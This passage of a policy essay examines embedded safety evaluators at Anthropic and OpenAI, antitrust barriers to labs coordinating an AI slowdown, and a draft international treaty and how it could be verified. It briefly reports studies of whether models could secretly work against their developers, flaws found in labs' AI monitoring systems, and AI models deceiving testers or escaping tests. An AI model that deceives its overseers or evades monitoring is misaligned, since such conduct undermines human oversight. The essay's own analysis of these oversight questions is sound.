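On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Under his plan, the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work.

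Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October.

### What Anthropic has delivered

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

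This is a big improvement on METR's earlier position. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that METR had only helped companies pilot informal tests and had no formal arrangements with them.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explained that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details if they really matter. They could matter quite often, because the architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning appears in readable text, and an evaluator might need to know it to judge whether M can be monitored at all.

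METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Amodei's promise of no editorial control therefore covers METR but not yet SecureBio.

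METR's team is also small, with six evaluators. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees, judging by the staff numbers behind the July letter's tally, or roughly 930 for each evaluator. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having nobody there, and regarded it as a pilot.

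### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is still under discussion |
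| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These investigations are useful, but the assessors have less access than most OpenAI employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she added that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. A researcher who thinks the company has misjudged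 M may therefore be unable to tell Apollo in confidence.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

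OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In an earlier review, between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI's terms have improved since then, and Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

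Even so, critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, until recently a safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. He and two colleagues see the November terms as a retreat. OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. They therefore have a grievance as well as inside knowledge, but the published terms support their view even without their testimony.

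The criticism is only partly right about Anthropic, because METR's access there is close to an employee's. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that both companies' commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought even well-meaning labs find real access expensive and annoying to provide because they have intellectual property to protect.

The time allowed matters as much as the access. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned for two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Three people working eight-hour days would have needed about 49 days to read all of the agents' roughly 70,000 messages and files at one minute each. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had significantly worse judgement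 than human researchers.

### METR's donors and friends

Critics say METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, partly funds METR. It notes that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

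METR's own account of its funding neither confirms nor rules out the allegation. It names many donors, not including Open Philanthropy, but the list ends with "many others". METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier companies' employees. Under those rules, Karnofsky could not direct money to METR while working at Anthropic, but an organisation he used to run would not be barred from giving it a grant.

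Sacks is right that METR has had money through an Anthropic investor, and this tie is easier to confirm. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. It is less clear which way this would bias METR, because Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

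METR also has personal ties to OpenAI. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is on OpenAI's board. But excluding everyone with a connection to a lab would leave very few evaluators who could understand the evidence.

METR's best answer to doubts about its independence is its record of publishing criticism of the companies that give it access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though this does not mean METR thought the risk was high. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its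 work. METR also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

After the February review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report and prepared an updated review to match. This follow-up is less reassuring because Anthropic had no obligation to do more than revise its text.

METR also depends on the labs for free use of their models ("significant free tokens") and, above all, needs them to keep letting it in. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged weighing the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, which is better evidence of dependence than any donor's marriage.

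### Accenture's billion dollars

Accenture, the consulting company, is in a different position because Anthropic pays it. The American Conservative wrote that Anthropic had hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" in building capacity for such work. That is a forecast of each company's spending, and Anthropic has not said how much of its share will go to Accenture, so a $1 billion contract is unconfirmed.

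The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* confirmed that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If the whole $1 billion did go to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose that, but the loss might be harder for Faculty, the much smaller AI business within Accenture that leads the evaluations.

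On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. There is no sign that Accenture's pay depends on its findings, but it has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A harsh report on Claude could hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt.

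Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets this criterion much more clearly than its arrangement with Accenture does.

### Karpf's objection about penalties

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the supervisors are there only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. A lab that invites an evaluator in can also ask them to leave.

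How well a penalty deters depends on the chance that somebody discovers the offence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab would gain $500 million by releasing M on time and hiding a danger in it. If the truth came out, damage to the lab's reputation would cost it $200 million, and a law might add a $1 billion fine.

| | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
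| No evaluators, no fine | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |
| Evaluators only | 80% | $200 million | $160 million |
| Fine only | 10% | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| Evaluators and a fine | 80% | $1.2 billion | $960 million |

Hiding the danger is not worth the risk to a lab only when evaluators can see inside it and the penalties are large. This supports Karpf's point about penalties, but it also shows why evaluators are worth having before any law exists, since a regulator that could impose large fines but couldn't see inside the lab would achieve little. In November, Amodei asked for embedded evaluators to be required by law and for the government to have the power to block models, which partly answers the objection.

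Regulators also have to use the penalties available to them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but the Fed had been slow to force the bank to fix them.

Karpf's other objection concerns pay. He cites Anthropic advertisements offering about $400,000 for entry-level jobs. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will come from people invested in the company. The donations METR receives partly address the concern about who funds the salaries. But Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, has written that it competes directly with the labs for staff, so its evaluators still have reason to leave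 for them.

Karpf thinks the likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so an honest audit could have cost it much more than the audit fee. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but had separated from it before Enron failed.)

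### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on whether such arrangements distort what auditors report comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

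In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Other engineers repeated some of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 59 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid pollution), but auditors reported that only 7 per cent did, so they missed at least seven in eight offenders. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

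Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the old system because Anthropic chose its evaluator and pays it. Its arrangement with METR resembles that system only in that Anthropic chose the evaluator. But the researchers changed several things at once, so their main result cannot separate the effect of central payment from the effects of random assignment and the repeat readings. Moving Accenture's fee into a common fund might do much less on its own.

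Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, whereas SecureBio specializes in biology and Goodfire studies models' internals, so a lottery could easily send the wrong specialists. Engineers in Gujarat could also check an audit by measuring the same chimney again, which is not possible for the claim that catastrophic risk is very low.

A second team could check some evaluations, for example by rerunning a hacking test on M or re-examining a random sample of the training records that the first team passed. The prospect of such a check should make evaluators more careful, whoever pays them, provided that the lab has to give the second team access.

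## Agreements between competing companies and competition law

Once evaluators can confirm what a rival is doing, companies can start to make agreements with each other. The second step of Amodei's September plan is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He considers regulation the most effective way to pace AI. But laws take time to pass, so he thinks companies should also set standards together voluntarily, The Indian Express reported.

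Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, makes it difficult for competing AI companies to agree to slow development. One of its main purposes is to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less than they would if they competed, and improving products more slowly is one way of offering less. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

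### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se. A plaintiff then has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits.

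Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Suppose labs A and B agree to release nothing more capable than model M for a year. Even if they never discuss prices, each can keep charging for M without worrying that the other will release something better. If A held back on its own, it would not violate Section 1, which applies only to agreements.

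A court might still look at the effects of an agreement between labs. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreements between rivals. Labs could argue that safe frontier AI needs such agreements too, though the Court ruled against the football limits even under the rule of reason.

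The rule of reason also leaves little room for arguments about safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price for a project, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and that an exception for potentially dangerous products would practically repeal the law.

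Labs could argue that common safety tests improve competition by giving customers better information and safer products. That argument is much harder to make for a limit on the pace of development, because the extra safety comes from competing less. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction. Bridge collapses also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the potential scale of an AI disaster is a better reason to treat AI differently. But the engineers' case suggests that labs should take that argument to Congress.

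### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development", which describes a pacing agreement quite well. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies try to justify any agreement. They must show that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

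Two decisions by the European Commission show how competition law could apply to agreements between AI companies. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler wasn't fined because it had reported the cartel. But in 1999, the Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, since buyers would save on electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution.

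An AI agreement that removed only the most dangerous products might resemble the washing machine case. A general limit on progress would be harder to justify, because it would also hold back harmless improvements that customers want.

### Four kinds of agreement

The labs could cooperate on safety in several ways without agreeing to slow down. The table runs from the least exposed to the most.

| Agreement | Example | Main competition concern | Legal exposure |
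|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | A tells B how M escaped from a test | The report could reveal commercial plans | Low |
| Common test methods | A and B use the same hacking test | The test could favour its designers' models | Low to moderate |
| Common release conditions | Neither releases a model that fails the test | Rivals jointly decide when products reach customers | High |
| Shared cap on training or capability | Neither exceeds an agreed score for a year | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy | Highest |

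Incident reports already have some legal protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a report that, for example, an AI model has learned to deceive its testers.

The legal risk also depends on what information companies share. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act even without an agreement on prices, and even if the data are aggregated. Warning rivals about a flaw in an AI model would be fairly safe, but telling them the date of the next training run would be riskier because it would help them coordinate their releases.

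OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. If so, that is unfortunate, because tests are most useful before release.

Common release conditions carry more legal risk because competitors jointly decide how test results affect their products. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and reduced the danger. The scheme raises little legal concern if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a court could find a signed pausing agreement illegal per se.

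As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's product. It would be safer for labs to agree only on the test, publish their results, and decide individually what to do next.

A shared cap carries the most antitrust risk. OpenAI's November proposal for common limits on superintelligence would rely on an agreement between labs, so it is riskier in this respect than Anthropic's request for a law. Such an agreement would also be hard to make both effective and legally safe. Labs need firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties to trust each other, but Felstead points out that these would also prove to a court that they had an agreement.

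### The lawsuit against four labs

On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) under Section 1. They want damages, which American antitrust law triples, and a court order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint, Buist v. Anthropic, cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public.

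According to the complaint, Amodei made the proposal in his essay of 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis accepted it that day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. This seems unfair, because a careful company would also ask for permission. Even so, their argument could make other companies reluctant to raise legal doubts in public.

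The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

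The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Altman and the others agreed with Amodei that AI should slow down, but they did not necessarily promise him that they would slow their own models. The weeks of joint work are better evidence of coordination, though the companies could have spent them discussing tests or security. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement, rather than each company's own safety problems, made their subscriptions worse.

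Even a weak case can be worrying when the possible damages are large. Suppose 50 million people pay $240 a year each, and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less. Each person loses $12 a year, which the court would triple to $36. Total damages would be $1.8 billion for each year of the slowdown.

In October, SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, a judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural, so it does not show whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

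### Legal ways to coordinate

| Route | What it allows | Who supervises | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint petitioning | Asking the government for rules together | Courts, if someone sues | Private deals made in the meantime |
| Standard-setting protections | Writing technical standards in an open process | The standards body and the courts | The companies taking part, and any cap |
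| Business review letter | A plan that the Justice Department does not intend to challenge | The Justice Department | Lawsuits by states and customers |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress permits | An agency that Congress chooses | Anything outside the exemption |
| Legal mandate | Slowing down without an agreement | A regulator | Side deals that the law does not require |

Companies may lobby together even if the law they want would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned against truckers. The protection fits the July letter well, whose signatories asked the US government to support pacing tools. It would not cover a private agreement to slow down while Congress debated.

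The rules for technical standards are stricter. Steel conduit makers once packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Many governments routinely adopted the code, but in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying. Frontier labs could face a similar antitrust case if they wrote a safety test that open-weight models were bound to fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

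American law gives standards bodies some protection if they use an open and balanced process and notify the authorities. Courts judge them under the rule of reason, and they are not liable for triple damages. But the companies taking part do not get this protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives similar protection to companies' joint research, though it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, provided they have time limits and a public review process.

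A business review letter is easier to get because it needs no new law. Labs would describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would say whether it intended to challenge the plan. But the letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the Buist case could have gone ahead even with a letter in place. The "narrow waiver" for safety conversations that Amodei wants the government to issue could have the same problem. If federal agencies grant it without an act of Congress, it may be little more than their promise not to sue.

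Congress could create a supervised exemption from competition law. The Defense Production Act already has one for voluntary agreements that support national defence. A federal official has to attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. A similar exemption for AI could let companies discuss how to contain a dangerous model while banning talks about prices and customers.

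General guidance would also help with incident reports and common tests. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to create safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Felstead's work, also raised the concern that competition law could discourage joint safety tests.

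US antitrust officials have been cautious. Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said in April that he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies to break the rules on information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was blunter in September, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

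### The cartel objection

Ferguson worried that regulation would keep new companies out while an exemption let the existing ones stop competing. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told AI companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a September column in The Patriot Post by the commentator Erick Erickson, included the quote. Erickson argued that Amodei wanted Washington involved because talks between rivals about their pace of development would otherwise be illegal. He also disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

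In October, The American Conservative gave the fullest version of the argument. Frontier labs spend enormous sums because they fear falling behind, and a joint slowdown would let them cut that spending without being overtaken. The magazine also compared evaluators to the published prices that railway cartels once lobbied for, which made it easy to catch a member secretly undercutting the others. Evaluators could similarly catch a lab that was improving its models too quickly.

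The comparison is good, but it applies to any enforceable agreement, including one that prevents a disaster. It also gives evaluators a good reason to send details of a lab's training plans to a regulator and not to the lab's rivals.

Amodei answers the legal part of the objection by saying he asked for government help openly, and only for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Lehane did not think companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows coordination to prevent catastrophes. Even if all of them are right about safety talks, a limit on the speed of AI development could still require new legislation.

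The extent of the companies' private requests is less clear. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown. If the report is accurate, the request goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver, and the critics have a stronger case.

### Whether a legal limit solves the problem

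Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross certain capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would largely solve the legal problem, but customers would still get slower progress, and labs could still save money. The law would be justified only if the extra safety was worth more than what customers lost.

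The American Conservative gives a historical example of how a mandate can go wrong. In 1933, Congress let industries draft their own codes of fair competition, which became binding once the president approved them and were exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935, partly because Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power. A pacing law would come close to repeating this if it required labs to agree on a limit to the pace of development and an agency simply approved the result.

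In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, had no antitrust immunity when it drove cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market, because the state had not actively supervised the board. If California let a committee of lab employees set the pace of AI development, state officials would have to actively review its decisions for the committee to have immunity.

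The form of the limit also determines who benefits. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger scores 80, and both normally gain 15 points a year. If a law slows only the leading lab, to 5 points a year, the challenger catches up after two years, with both at 110. If the law lets every lab improve by 10 per cent a year, the two labs reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22.

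Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). A limit on the frontier alone could do that if compliance costs did not keep smaller companies out. Percentage limits, or quotas based on each lab's current size, would protect the leaders much as a cartel would.

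## An international slowdown and how it could be verified

Neither a pact between American companies nor an American law would bind a lab in Beijing. Governments would need a treaty for that, and a way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose staff consider superintelligence a threat to human survival.

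Their 15-article draft, published in November 2025, would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They accept that the political will for this does not exist yet. But writing a full text means settling questions that most calls for cooperation leave open, such as who can order an inspection and what happens to a country that cheats.

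### The draft agreement's limits

Any country could join, but an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body. The technical body would maintain the definitions and thresholds. Its head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

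The limits on training depend on computing operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If M took 10²⁶ operations to train, it would exceed the limit a hundredfold. People could keep using existing models, since nobody can recall the downloadable ones, but they could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

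The draft's chip rules apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to move them to declared facilities, where they could still run permitted models. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally block sales to countries outside the agreement.

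Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of that size is of little use for banned training unless algorithms improve. But the computing needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After two more years at that rate, the 16 chips could match the capability produced by today's two-year run in about 81 days, and after four years in about nine days.

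For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Countries would have to monitor or ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training over scattered computers. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a single application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

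### Inspections, breaches and withdrawal

If a country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But both council members, China and the United States, would have to approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. Both would also have to agree to any formal finding that either had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a suspected country veto a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

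The draft partly makes up for this weakness by relying on spying. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, which would run their own investigations. The draft would also bar parties from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding sites from them.

Any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could also take "protective actions". It should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, but it could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

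Scher and colleagues want this written down because a clear threat deters cheating and clear rules make the threat harder to abuse. But the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe when the data centre belongs to a nuclear power. Intelligence about hidden weapons has also been badly wrong before, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, the remaining members could act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

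### AI 2040 and the nuclear models

The AI Futures Project describes a later and shorter halt in Plan A of its AI 2040 scenario. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research becomes transparent.

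Plan A would give the world several more years of progress and more evidence of how advanced AI goes wrong, but it would make the inspectors' job harder. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can do AI research, or can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. A year later, AI was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, with people supervising, so a treaty based on their draft might already need stricter checks on running models.

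Other proposals draw on nuclear institutions. OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Such an agency would audit AI labs without owning them. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, went further and would have had an international authority own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected it.

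Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who steals a trained model can make as many copies as they can store. Even so, nuclear controls failed to stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from testing weapons after the main treaty against their spread came into force in 1970. The world has lived with those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not survive even one unsafe superintelligence, so their draft is much harsher.

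### What inspectors can check

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records and serial numbers | Chips that a country bought but did not declare | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small clusters, and what the chips in any building are doing |
| Workload records | Banned training on declared chips | Undeclared chips, and work disguised as something permitted |
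| Inspections | Whether a suspected site holds chips | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that leave little physical trace | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |
| Intelligence gathering | Hiring, chip rentals and private communications | Small teams with good security |

Power use is a good way to find big sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images can show the transmission lines. A hundred chips need only 70 kilowatts, which is much easier to hide.

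Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. On their figures for training speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and one of 100 chips in about four months. Finding chips is therefore not enough to enforce a limit that low. Searching for chips would be much more effective against a model like M, because 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

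Sales records help find the smaller clusters, but they identify only the first buyer. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Inspectors would have to trace those chips through black-market dealers, repair shops and informers.

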